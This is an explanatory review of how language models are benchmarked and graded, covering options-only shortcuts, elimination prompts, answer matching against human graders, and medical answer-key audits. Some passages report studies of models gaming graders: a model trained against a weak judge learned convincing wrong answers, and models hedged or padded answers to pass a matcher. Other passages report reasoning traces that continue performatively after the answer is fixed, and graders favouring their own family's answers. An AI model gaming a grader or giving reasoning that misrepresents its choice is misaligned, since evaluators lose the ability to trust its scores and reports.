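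| Eliminating | Spiders do not eat grass and rabbits do not eat mice, so that food chain is wrong |
| Noting patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" of the numbers |

On ARC, shallow cues were the only strategy clearly associated with wrong answers. On MMLU, no strategy predicted whether the model would be right.

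When a trace included a guess at the hidden question, the researchers checked whether the guess meant the same as the original. On ARC, it did in 83% of cases where the model chose the right option and in 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue from this that options-only success does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the benchmark. A model needs some knowledge of biology to reject a false food chain, and more than that to infer the missing question from the options. Students with partial knowledge guess in similar ways. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers read the traces and repair only the items that models solve through shallow cues.

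One such question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the bottle as the odd one out and was wrong.

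The argument is a convincing defence of benchmarks meant to test knowledge in general. It is less reassuring about whether a model can produce an answer unaided, because a model that infers the question from the options did not have to generate the answer.

The gap between 83% and 9% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model picks ferritin because of a shallow cue and then writes a question to fit that choice. The question will probably be about iron and match the original. If the cue leads it to pick sodium instead, its question will be about sodium and won't match. Correct choices would then coincide with matching questions even if the model never inferred anything. The same doubt applies to the shortcut check that Balepur and colleagues built into BenchMarker.

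### Whether a trace shows how the model chose

These findings assume that a model's written reasoning is related to its choice. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested this in three ways. First, they let models reason before answering. The models mostly kept the same answers, so reasoning did not replace one way of choosing with another. Second, they had GPT-5 identify the chosen option from the reasoning trace, which it did correctly more than 90% of the time. Third, they altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or replacing it with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

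The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", and the checks support only that. A justification that a model makes up after choosing an answer would pass the first two checks. The third used obvious changes, such as a banana among scientific purposes, and a model that mentions those might still fail to mention that one option is slightly longer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while the models were still reasoning. On easy MMLU questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a second model reading the trace could. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high reduced the text it generated on MMLU by up to 80%, with similar accuracy.

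On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions take several steps, stopping early saved up to 30%, and more of the reasoning seemed to be needed. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the model's belief. Reasoning traces therefore seem more informative on hard questions than on easy ones.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in nine smaller open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. In the most common form, the model's answer was already fixed internally, but its written reasoning continued as if the answer were still undecided.

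When a question is easy, a trace that rejects the other options is poor evidence that the model needed to reject them. For example, a model might choose ferritin at once and then write a paragraph rejecting each of the other three tests. Anyone coding the trace would label it as elimination, although elimination had no part in the choice.

### Asking a model to eliminate

Researchers can avoid interpreting traces by asking for elimination directly. Two papers from 2023 did so and seemed to disagree.

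In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) had FLAN-T5-XL, a small Google model, score every option, and they blanked out those that scored below the average. The model then chose from the rest. This method beat choosing directly on five of eight tasks and came close on the other three. In a second set of tasks, it improved performance on all four that tested logic, by up to 18.8 points, but hurt performance on all four that relied on common sense or social understanding.

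In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) asked models to name the wrong answer to two-option questions, which is logically the same as naming the right one. GPT-3.5 and every version of LLaMA-2 and Falcon they tested were less accurate at this than at naming the right answer on all four datasets, and the smaller models often scored below chance. The gap was smaller for larger models. On questions with more options, accuracy fell with each round of elimination as errors compounded.

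In one experiment in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models for the correct option, dropped the options whose letters received below-average probability, and asked again. Average accuracy over six models rose from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro and from 69.6% to 75.9% on seven-option arithmetic. With only three options, the gain was less than one percentage point.

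In the other experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for an incorrect option and used the answer probabilities to decide which options to drop. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 43.0% to 26.5%. When it removed options one at a time this way, it scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. These models could therefore rank options by how likely they were to be right, but could not reliably answer when asked which were wrong. The researchers suspect that training texts explain right answers much more often than wrong ones.

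None of those models was trained to reason. *Check The Scoreboard*, from August 2026, includes many that were. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports a test in which 31 models listed every option they believed to be wrong. A model earned the share of distractors it had listed, or nothing if it listed the key. These are some of the results on ARC, compared with ordinary accuracy:

| Model | Choosing the answer (%) | Elimination score (%) |
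|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 14.2 |

The strongest models can evidently do what models from 2023 could not. Others did worse, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first place to eighteenth. The rankings under the two scoring rules correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.93 when the researchers only reworded the ordinary prompt.

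An elimination score gives partial credit, so it differs from the percentage of questions answered correctly. A model that eliminates only one of three distractors gets a third of a mark even if it can identify the correct answer, and crossing out two of four options at random would earn 33% on average. The paper describes the Llama models as reluctant to eliminate options, which may be true. But Llama 3.1 70B also scored exactly zero when asked to assign a probability to each option, so the grading program may have been unable to read the format of some of its answers.

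The high scores also don't prove that strong models use elimination in an ordinary test. ARC is easy for them, and a model that knows the answer can list the other three options as wrong without considering each one. A better experiment would test elimination only on questions that a model cannot answer in free text. If the model could still reject most of the distractors, partial knowledge would explain much of the 64%.

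### When options lower the score

Answer options can also lead a model away from an answer it could have given without them, as happened with some students asked about ulcerative colitis. The evidence for this effect in models comes from outside medicine.

*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, put the same questions to five commercial models in both formats. About 39% of the free-text answers were only partly right, and the researchers set these aside. The rest divided as follows, as percentages of all answers:

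| | Right with options | Wrong with options |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in free text | 21 | 6 |
| Failed in free text | 19 | 15 |

The options helped about three times as often as they hurt. But the 6% where they hurt came out of the 27% that passed in free text, so the models chose wrongly on more than a fifth of the questions they could answer well without options. In one example, all five models gave the right summary in free text, but four of them then chose a more dramatic distractor over the same answer. If something similar happens in medicine, comparing average scores will hide it, because the options help more often than they hurt. As noted earlier, the 64% would then be too low.

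In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case where the losses outnumbered the rescues. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One of their benchmarks, HiToM, uses stories in which characters move an object between containers and sometimes deceive one another. The model must say where the object is, or where one character thinks another believes it to be. One question offers 15 containers as options. The question still makes sense without the options because the answer is always a container named in the story.

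| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7 | 51.0 |

Removing the options raised the scores of the two reasoning models by more than 14 points each and lowered the score of the model that did not reason. Gong and colleagues conclude from the traces that, when the options were shown, the reasoning models stopped following the story and tried to justify one option after another.

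Length may be a simpler explanation. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may be cases where the model reached the limit before answering. Discussing 15 containers uses up tokens quickly. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its score rose to 70.6%, higher than its score without options, so the options may have hurt mostly by making the model write too much.

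Gong and colleagues also had the model reason about the story without seeing the options, with a limit on how long it could deliberate, and then match its conclusion to the list. This raised scores on HiToM but not on their other two benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench, where questions tend to be more open. One question asks why a girl watching a playground smiles at her friend. A model that has not seen the options can think of many sensible reasons, and the one it chooses may not be on the list.

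## Studies of automatic graders against human graders

Every free-text score depends on a grader. In *ROUNDS*, doubtful matches could account for about seven points of the free-text average. Researchers check an automatic grader by having people mark the same answers and counting how often their marks agree with the grader's.

### Grading by comparing words

The simplest method is exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Containment is looser and passes any answer that includes the reference as an unbroken run of words.

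Word-overlap scoring gives partial credit. A common version, token F1, combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "serum ferritin" and a model writes "ferritin", P is 1 and R is 1/2, so the score is 0.67.

| Answer | Should it pass? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
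|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serum ferritin | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
| Ferritin | Yes | Fail | Fail | 0.67 |
| Plasma ferritin level | Yes | Fail | Fail | 0.40 |
| Serum sodium | No | Fail | Fail | 0.50 |
| Not serum ferritin but serum iron | No | Fail | Pass | 0.50 |

No pass mark for token F1 would sort these answers correctly, because the wrong answer "serum sodium" scores higher than the correct answer "plasma ferritin level". *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) combines two of the methods. An answer passes if it contains the reference and is not much longer, or if its token F1 is at least 0.8. On the ferritin question, this rule would pass the last answer in the table and fail the second and third. The rule suits the reading test used in the paper, where the reference answers are phrases taken from a passage.

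Embedding similarity compares the meaning of texts rather than their spelling. A small language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A program then measures how close the two lists are. "Plasma ferritin level" should be close to "serum ferritin", but "serum iron", which is related but wrong, may be close too. Someone also has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

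Nananukul and Kejriwal compared two kinds of similarity score, word overlap and embedding similarity, with the verdicts of their grader, Claude Sonnet 5, on about 30,900 free-text medical answers. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random answer that Sonnet accepted has a higher similarity score than a random one that it rejected. An AUC of 0.5 would mean no relation. The AUC was 0.835 for word overlap and 0.871 for embeddings, so the rejected answer scored higher in about one in six pairs with word overlap and one in eight with embeddings.

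The AUC shows that Sonnet's verdicts are related to what the answers say, but it doesn't show which grader is right when they differ. The easiest cases are stronger evidence that Sonnet grades correctly, because it accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the key verbatim and rejected all 482 that repeated a distractor.

### Using a language model as the grader

A reference-free judge is a language model that sees the question and the answer and decides, from its own knowledge, whether the answer is correct. In answer matching, the grading model also sees the reference and only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same. The procedure has four steps:

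1. Choose questions that have a single correct answer without their options.
2. Give the model being tested only the stem, and have it mark off its final answer from its reasoning.
3. Give the stem, the reference answer and the final answer to a second model, the matcher, and ask whether the answers match.
4. Record 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the share of 1s.

A short prompt for the third step might read:

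> Question: Which blood test best confirms iron deficiency in an otherwise healthy adult?
>
> Reference answer: serum ferritin
>
> Response: plasma ferritin level
>
> Does the response match the reference answer? It may use different words or add detail, but it must cover everything in the reference. Do not judge whether the response is correct. Reply 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

To turn the matcher into a reference-free judge, one would delete the reference and ask whether the response is correct.

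The full prompt that Chandak and colleagues used allows a response to be more specific than the reference ("Labrador" for "dog") but not less specific. Numbers must agree to within 1%, so 0.667 would match a reference of 0.67, although the strict program in the test-exploitation study would have marked it wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave human graders similar instructions. They were to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail was not false.

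### Scott's π

The share of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with a perfect grader on 70% of the answers.

Scott's π corrects for this. Let P₀ be the share of answers on which the graders agree, and Pₑ the share on which they would agree if both gave verdicts at random, passing answers at their average rate. Then

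π = (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Suppose two graders each pass 120 of 200 answers and agree on 190. Their observed agreement, P₀, is 190/200 = 0.95. Each passes 60% of answers, so by chance they would both pass an answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both fail it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Their expected chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.52, and π is (0.95 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.90. For the grader that passes everything, π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

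Cohen's kappa, which the BenchMarker audit used, differs from π only in that it calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because kappa can be higher when the graders' pass rates differ. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and both pass 60%, kappa and π are both 0.58. If they still agree on 80% but one passes 70% and the other 50%, kappa rises to 0.60 while π stays at 0.58. The difference is small, but it gives a grader that is too lenient a higher score.

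### Agreement on mathematics

Chandak and colleagues first tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the MATH problems. They compared each method's verdicts with those of a program that checks whether two expressions are equal.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Reference-free judge, DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
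| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze (most probable option) | 0.07 |

The comparison between the two uses of DeepSeek v3 is the best controlled, since only the task and the reference changed. Having the reference mattered far more than model size. The small matcher, which had the reference, did much better than a judge that had about 400 times as many parameters but no reference.

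A grading method can also estimate average accuracy well while misgrading individual answers. Judging each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked the model correct on different questions.

Mathematical answers are easy for a matcher to grade because two expressions are either equal or not. A test with answers in words is more relevant to medicine.

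### Agreement on answers in words

No program can verify the answers to GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. They graded 800 responses on MMLU-Pro, 200 each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, with one response per question. They also graded all four models' responses to all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions (792 responses). They worked independently, with web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question. The comparison with automatic graders uses only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed their filter.

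On both benchmarks, the larger matchers, DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Scout, agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B's agreement was almost as high. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with the human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

The human graders could not judge most of these answers from their own knowledge, so they also compared them with the reference. The study therefore shows that a matcher applies a reference much as a careful person would, but not that the reference is right. A judge working without the reference would have been marked wrong for accepting a correct answer that the reference did not include. Such cases should be rare because the study used only questions with one correct answer, but this also means its result does not cover questions with several.

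*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports similar agreement on short answers. Two people marked 400 responses, drawn from five datasets, that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded against reference answers. Overall, Cohen's kappa was at least 0.93 between any two of the three graders. On the dataset where the two people agreed least, their kappa was 0.85, while Gemini's kappa with one of them was 0.97.

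*BLUEX v2* (2026) found lower agreement on open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Its grader, a model called Sabiá, checks each answer against a list of criteria. On 200 such checks, two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.69 and 0.64 with Sabiá, which mostly erred by passing points that the humans had failed. Deciding whether a longer answer satisfies a criterion leaves more room for judgement than deciding whether two short phrases mean the same, so the near-perfect agreement on short answers may not hold for other kinds of grading.

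As a grader, Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, agreed with the human graders only about as well as multiple choice did, or slightly better. Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching became good enough only with the models of the following two years.

### Why judges without a reference pass too many answers

In the same study, more than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as reference-free judges were false passes. Chandak and colleagues suggest that judges accept answers that merely look right, and that a tendency to agree with whatever they read may contribute. A judge also has to be able to answer a question to mark responses to it reliably, and it often can't answer hard ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, cites a finding that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves.

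In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments of its answers. The model answered school mathematics problems in a format that prevented it from reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. It then judged those answers without a reference, and training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted.

Before this training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Four fifths of the answers were wrong, so the overall pass rate was 72%. After training, the pass rate rose to 94%, but true accuracy was still about 20%. The model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families also all accepted 55% of the wrong answers, so requiring a unanimous panel did not solve the problem.

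Changing the order of work did help. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution with the proposed answer in view, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that works independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions.

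That limit is low for school mathematics and much higher for medicine. The best of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 34% of the free-text questions wrong. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. All twelve missed the same 107 questions in the multiple-choice test, and at least eight chose the same option on 94 of them. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, but where they are right, a judge that chose its own answer before grading could still accept a common wrong answer. A correct reference answer avoids this problem.

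Zhou's numbers come from small models that were deliberately weakened. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, its judge was slightly too strict. Reference-free judging is therefore most misleading on hard questions, which are the ones new benchmarks need.

### What grading costs

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on both benchmarks and found that answer matching with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher cost no more than multiple choice, even though a second model has to read every answer. With the cheaper Llama 4 Scout, it could cost less. Most of the money goes on generating the answers, which are longer when models have options to discuss.

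Those totals don't include the work people did to select suitable questions. Part of the saving may also come from models reasoning less when they aren't given answer options, which lowers their scores as well as their costs.

The medical study used a more expensive grader, Sonnet, which cost about $105 to grade both the free-text answers and the attempts to reconstruct hidden questions. The twelve models had produced their free-text answers for $18.85. If half of the $105 went on grading those answers, grading them cost more than twice as much as producing them. Each verdict cost less than a fifth of a cent, compared with nearly 4 pence per answer for marking in the study of 20 British medical schools.

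### What a check of 50 answers can establish

The veterinarian, the only person who checked Nananukul and Kejriwal's free-text grading, upheld 49 of the 50 verdicts, including all 25 rejections, and rated one acceptance borderline.

Even after this review, up to about 11% of Sonnet's rejections could be wrong. At that rate, the models' average free-text score would be about 56% instead of 51%, still 26 points lower than with the options. The review is therefore large enough to rule out grading errors as the main cause of the drop.

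The review is too small to estimate Sonnet's error rate precisely. If the borderline case counts as a mistake, the data are compatible with up to about 18% of acceptances being wrong, which would put the true average at 42%. The review also cannot show whether Sonnet was stricter with some models than with others, because it included at most five answers from each. Ruling out an error rate above 2% would take about 150 acceptances and 150 rejections with no mistakes.

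The veterinarian also saw Sonnet's verdict and reason before rating them, and seeing a plausible reason may incline people to agree. Marking the answers blind, as the two researchers did for MMLU-Pro, would have been a harder test. A physician might also have been stricter on some points of human medicine. But the veterinarian was willing to object, and flagged two answer keys as possibly wrong.

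### Answers written to pass

A model that can't answer a question could list several guesses, and the matcher might find the right one among them. The prompt Chandak and colleagues used leaves some room for this, because it allows a response to contain "additional possible correct answers". They acknowledge that they did not test such tricks.

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, did. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond normally and then in three manipulative ways:

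- at length, in 10 to 15 sentences instead of three or four
- vaguely, with several possible answers when unsure
- with a contradiction, giving the best option near the start and a wrong one near the end (for this, the models could see the options)

Four matchers graded the results. The manipulated answers mostly scored lower than the normal ones. Under pass/fail grading, giving several answers turned a fail into a pass on at most 9% of GPQA questions.

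This is good evidence that crude tricks do not work, but the averages slightly understate how much a model could gain by gaming the grader. The prompt for vague answers told the models to put gaming the grader ahead of accuracy, so they also spoiled answers they would have got right. A model that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong would keep most of the gains and avoid most of the losses. How much it could gain is unclear, because some of the answers that went from fail to pass would have passed on a second attempt anyway.

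The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) explicitly forbids hedging. It fails any answer of the form "X or Y" unless every candidate is correct, so "serum ferritin or serum iron" would fail. On questions with a single answer, the grader agreed with a human annotator 98% of the time, so the rule seems easy for a model to apply.

Asking for a plain pass or fail also helps. When Khatore and colleagues let matchers give scores between 0 and 1, manipulation raised the score on 13% to 49% of GPQA questions. These figures are not comparable with the 9%, because any increase counted, but scores were also generally higher under this system. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that the in-between verdicts "partial" and "cannot judge" changed most often when four graders judged the same answers twice. Most of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct.

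The choice of matcher mattered more than any of the tricks. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, was far too lenient and passed every answer in some sets. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B matched mathematical answers almost perfectly. Size is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and each new matcher needs to be checked against human grades.

None of these tricks was adapted to the grader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some graders passed responses with no real content, but that retraining graders to resist such responses worked. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) leaves attacks optimised against a particular grader to future work. Zhou's experiment suggests what can happen when a model is trained against a weak judge, but that judge had no reference answer. Until someone runs the same experiment on an answer-matching grader, the suggestion by Chandak and colleagues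 to publish multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores seems sensible, because a model that did well only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

### Graders that favour their own answers

Language models sometimes prefer their own answers or those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. When the judges ranked answers on overall quality, without grading criteria, seven of the eight still favoured their own.

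Judges' bias toward their own work varies in size between models. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, corrected for each judge's general strictness and for the scores other judges gave the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored its own work 0.83 points higher, about twice the gap between the top two models. Grok 4.5 scored its own work only 0.11 points higher.

A model judge's preference for its own answers isn't always a mistake. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of strong judges on checkable tasks, where most of this preference was justified because the judges' answers were right. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answers.

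Bias is clearest when graders judge overall quality, where style can influence the result. Matching leaves less room for self-preference, and the evidence so far suggests that matchers show little of it. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of it in their three matchers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators about equally well on its own short answers and on GPT-4o's. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in graders that followed a written rubric, but with only one model from each of two families, it could not rule out the bias.

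The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a company whose models are not in the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this by grading with Anthropic's Sonnet, since none of the fourteen models they tested came from Anthropic. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini was both a grader and one of the models tested.

### Graders that override the reference

A matcher may also ignore the reference when it conflicts with what the model has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. If the reference for the ferritin question became "serum sodium", a matcher following instructions should pass "serum sodium" and fail "serum ferritin".

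GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to school science questions correctly with the original references, but 49.8% with references swapped at random, mostly because graders rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and by less than three points on all four datasets. Accuracy generally fell less for models trained to reason. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the science questions fell by 49 points without reasoning and by 14 with it.

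For a benchmark with correct references, this hardly matters, since even GPT-4o graded well when the reference was right. If a key is wrong or out of date, an older matcher may partly act as a reference-free judge, passing some answers that contradict the key and failing some that agree with it. The scores would then depend on the matcher's background knowledge, even when the matcher is right. A newer matcher will apply the wrong key consistently, which makes the error easier to find and correct.

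### When the grading model changes

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so a benchmark graded this year may not have the same grader next year. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Scores shifted between versions in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model became unavailable during the study.

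*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models scored research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one, so newer graders are not always stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. An average would have hidden this failure, and adjusting the scores could not have repaired it, because they no longer distinguished most of the proposals from one another.

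Answer matching should be less sensitive to a change of grader model than scoring on a scale, because the grader only decides whether an answer matches. Chandak and colleagues came closest to testing this when they graded the same answers with DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B. A few models changed places in the rankings, but none of the changes was statistically significant. These three graders differ more than successive versions of one model usually do, so the result suggests that updating a grader would have little effect on rankings. A new version could still shift every score by a few points.

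Researchers can avoid the problem by using an open model that they can store and rerun. If they use a hosted one, they can regrade a fixed set of answers whenever the version changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls. Nananukul and Kejriwal published all of Sonnet 5's verdicts with the exact model identifiers and dates. Others can therefore reproduce their analysis, but if Anthropic changes or withdraws Sonnet 5, nobody will be able to grade a new model in quite the same way.

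## The particular difficulties of grading biomedical answers

Even if a grader never changes, it needs a standard for what counts as a correct medical answer. Model graders and people agree almost perfectly on short answers to general questions, but they seem to agree less on medical ones. Testoni and Calixto asked an intensive-care clinician to check how GPT-5-mini had graded free-text answers to licensing-exam questions. The clinician and the model gave the same verdict 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Only one clinician took part, so it is unclear how often two clinicians would have agreed.

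### Four answers to the ferritin question

Suppose that four models give these answers to the ferritin question, for which the reference answer is "serum ferritin":

| Answer | What the grader has to decide | Likely verdict from answer matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin | Is it a synonym? | Pass |
| Iron studies | Is it too general? | Fail |
| Transferrin saturation | Is it a defensible alternative? | Fail |
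| Ferritin or a bone marrow biopsy | Can a model give a list? | Depends on the prompt |

A grader can easily accept "ferritin" for "serum ferritin", because laboratories normally measure ferritin in serum. But "calcium" and "ionised calcium" are different tests, so the grader needs some medical knowledge even to recognise a synonym.

"Iron studies" usually include ferritin, so a doctor who ordered them would get the right result. The answer is good enough if the aim is to see whether the patient would get the right test, but it doesn't show that the model knows which result in the panel matters. The answer would fail under the grading prompt that Chandak and colleagues used, because it is less specific than the reference.

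Transferrin saturation is the share of an iron-carrying protein's capacity in use, and it falls when iron runs low. Ferritin is the better test in a healthy adult, so failing this answer is reasonable. The case for transferrin saturation would be much stronger if the patient had a chronic inflammatory disease, which can raise ferritin. A matcher instructed only to compare the answer with the reference, not to judge whether the answer is correct, cannot take this into account and will fail a defensible alternative just as it fails "serum sodium".

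The last answer is a hedge, and it should fail under the earlier rule that every candidate in a hedged answer must be correct. A bone marrow biopsy is not a blood test, and few doctors would perform one on a healthy adult. A grader might still accept both candidates, because a stained sample of marrow shows the body's iron stores directly and doctors long treated it as the definitive test.

### Names, numbers and advice

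A program that grades answers by comparing spelling would mark some correct drug and gene names wrong and accept some incorrect ones. It would treat paracetamol and acetaminophen as different drugs, and HER2 and ERBB2 as different genes, although each pair is two names for the same thing. It would also accept hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, in place of hydroxyzine, which treats allergies, and BRCA1 in place of BRCA2, a different gene. A language model will usually grade such common names correctly, so the risk of error is probably greatest with new drugs and obscure genes.

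A grader has to check units as well as numbers. A blood glucose of 126 mg/dL is the same as 7 mmol/L, but 5 mg of a drug is a thousand times as much as 5 micrograms. Thresholds are even harder to grade because they can differ between guidelines. If the reference answer defines iron deficiency as a ferritin level below 15 micrograms per litre and a model answers "below 30", that figure may come from a different guideline.

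A single negation can reverse an answer. "A normal ferritin level does not rule out iron deficiency" is true of a patient with inflammation, but removing "not" would make it dangerous advice. The two versions share nearly all their words, so their word-overlap scores would be nearly the same.

Answers also go out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, but its prompt gives no date, so a model has to assume the question is about today's rules. One general practitioner wrote all the answer keys. One key turned out to be wrong, and the correction favoured the models. If the keys were wrong for two of the leading model's answers that were marked correct, the benchmark's main conclusion would change.

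Finally, a correct answer can come with harmful advice. A response to a 60-year-old man may contain the correct diagnosis of iron-deficiency anaemia, but also the advice that iron tablets will cure it and that he needs no more tests. A matcher that compares only the diagnosis will pass this response, although the advice could delay the discovery of bowel cancer.

### An audit of the answer keys

A grader that applies the reference answer perfectly can still misgrade a response if the reference answer is wrong. In an audit from November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 answer keys from their four medical benchmarks. They chose 445 of the questions because their four leading models disagreed on them, and 107 because all twelve models had missed them. The other 60 were a random sample of the questions that all twelve had answered correctly.

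Opus received each question with its options and answer key, but not the models' answers or the reason the question had been selected. It chose its own answer before rating the key. Whenever it flagged a key, a second automated reviewer tried to defend the key, and the flag was kept only if that reviewer also rejected the key. The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 flags.

| Reason for the flag | Leading models disagreed (445) | All twelve missed (107) | All twelve solved (60) |
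|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| Another option equally defensible | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong key | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Outdated key | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 65 | 0 |

The researchers flagged 20% of the keys they audited, but they had picked nine tenths of those questions because models had trouble with them, so 20% is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. The 125 flagged questions are about 4% of the full 3,076, though the true share of errors could be higher. Nobody audited the nearly 1,100 questions that fell into none of the three groups, and finding no errors in a sample of 60 easy questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% among the easy questions.

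Some of the questions that every model missed have obvious defects, such as garbled options or a reference to a figure that the dataset doesn't include. Others depend on interpretation. One asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage everyday activities, is adequate on its own for judging outcomes after a stroke. The answer in the answer key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

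No clinician has judged whether the flags are correct. On 59 of the flagged questions, at least eight models had chosen the same option that the key marks wrong, and on 45 of these the second reviewer chose it too. This agreement would be expected if the key is wrong, but also if language models have all learned the same mistake from similar training text. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, selected questions for audit in a similar way but had experts review them. The experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 had answered correctly.

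Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and didn't change the ranking, except to separate two models that had been tied. Bad answer keys therefore matter little for comparing these models, but they matter more for judging how close a model is to a perfect score.

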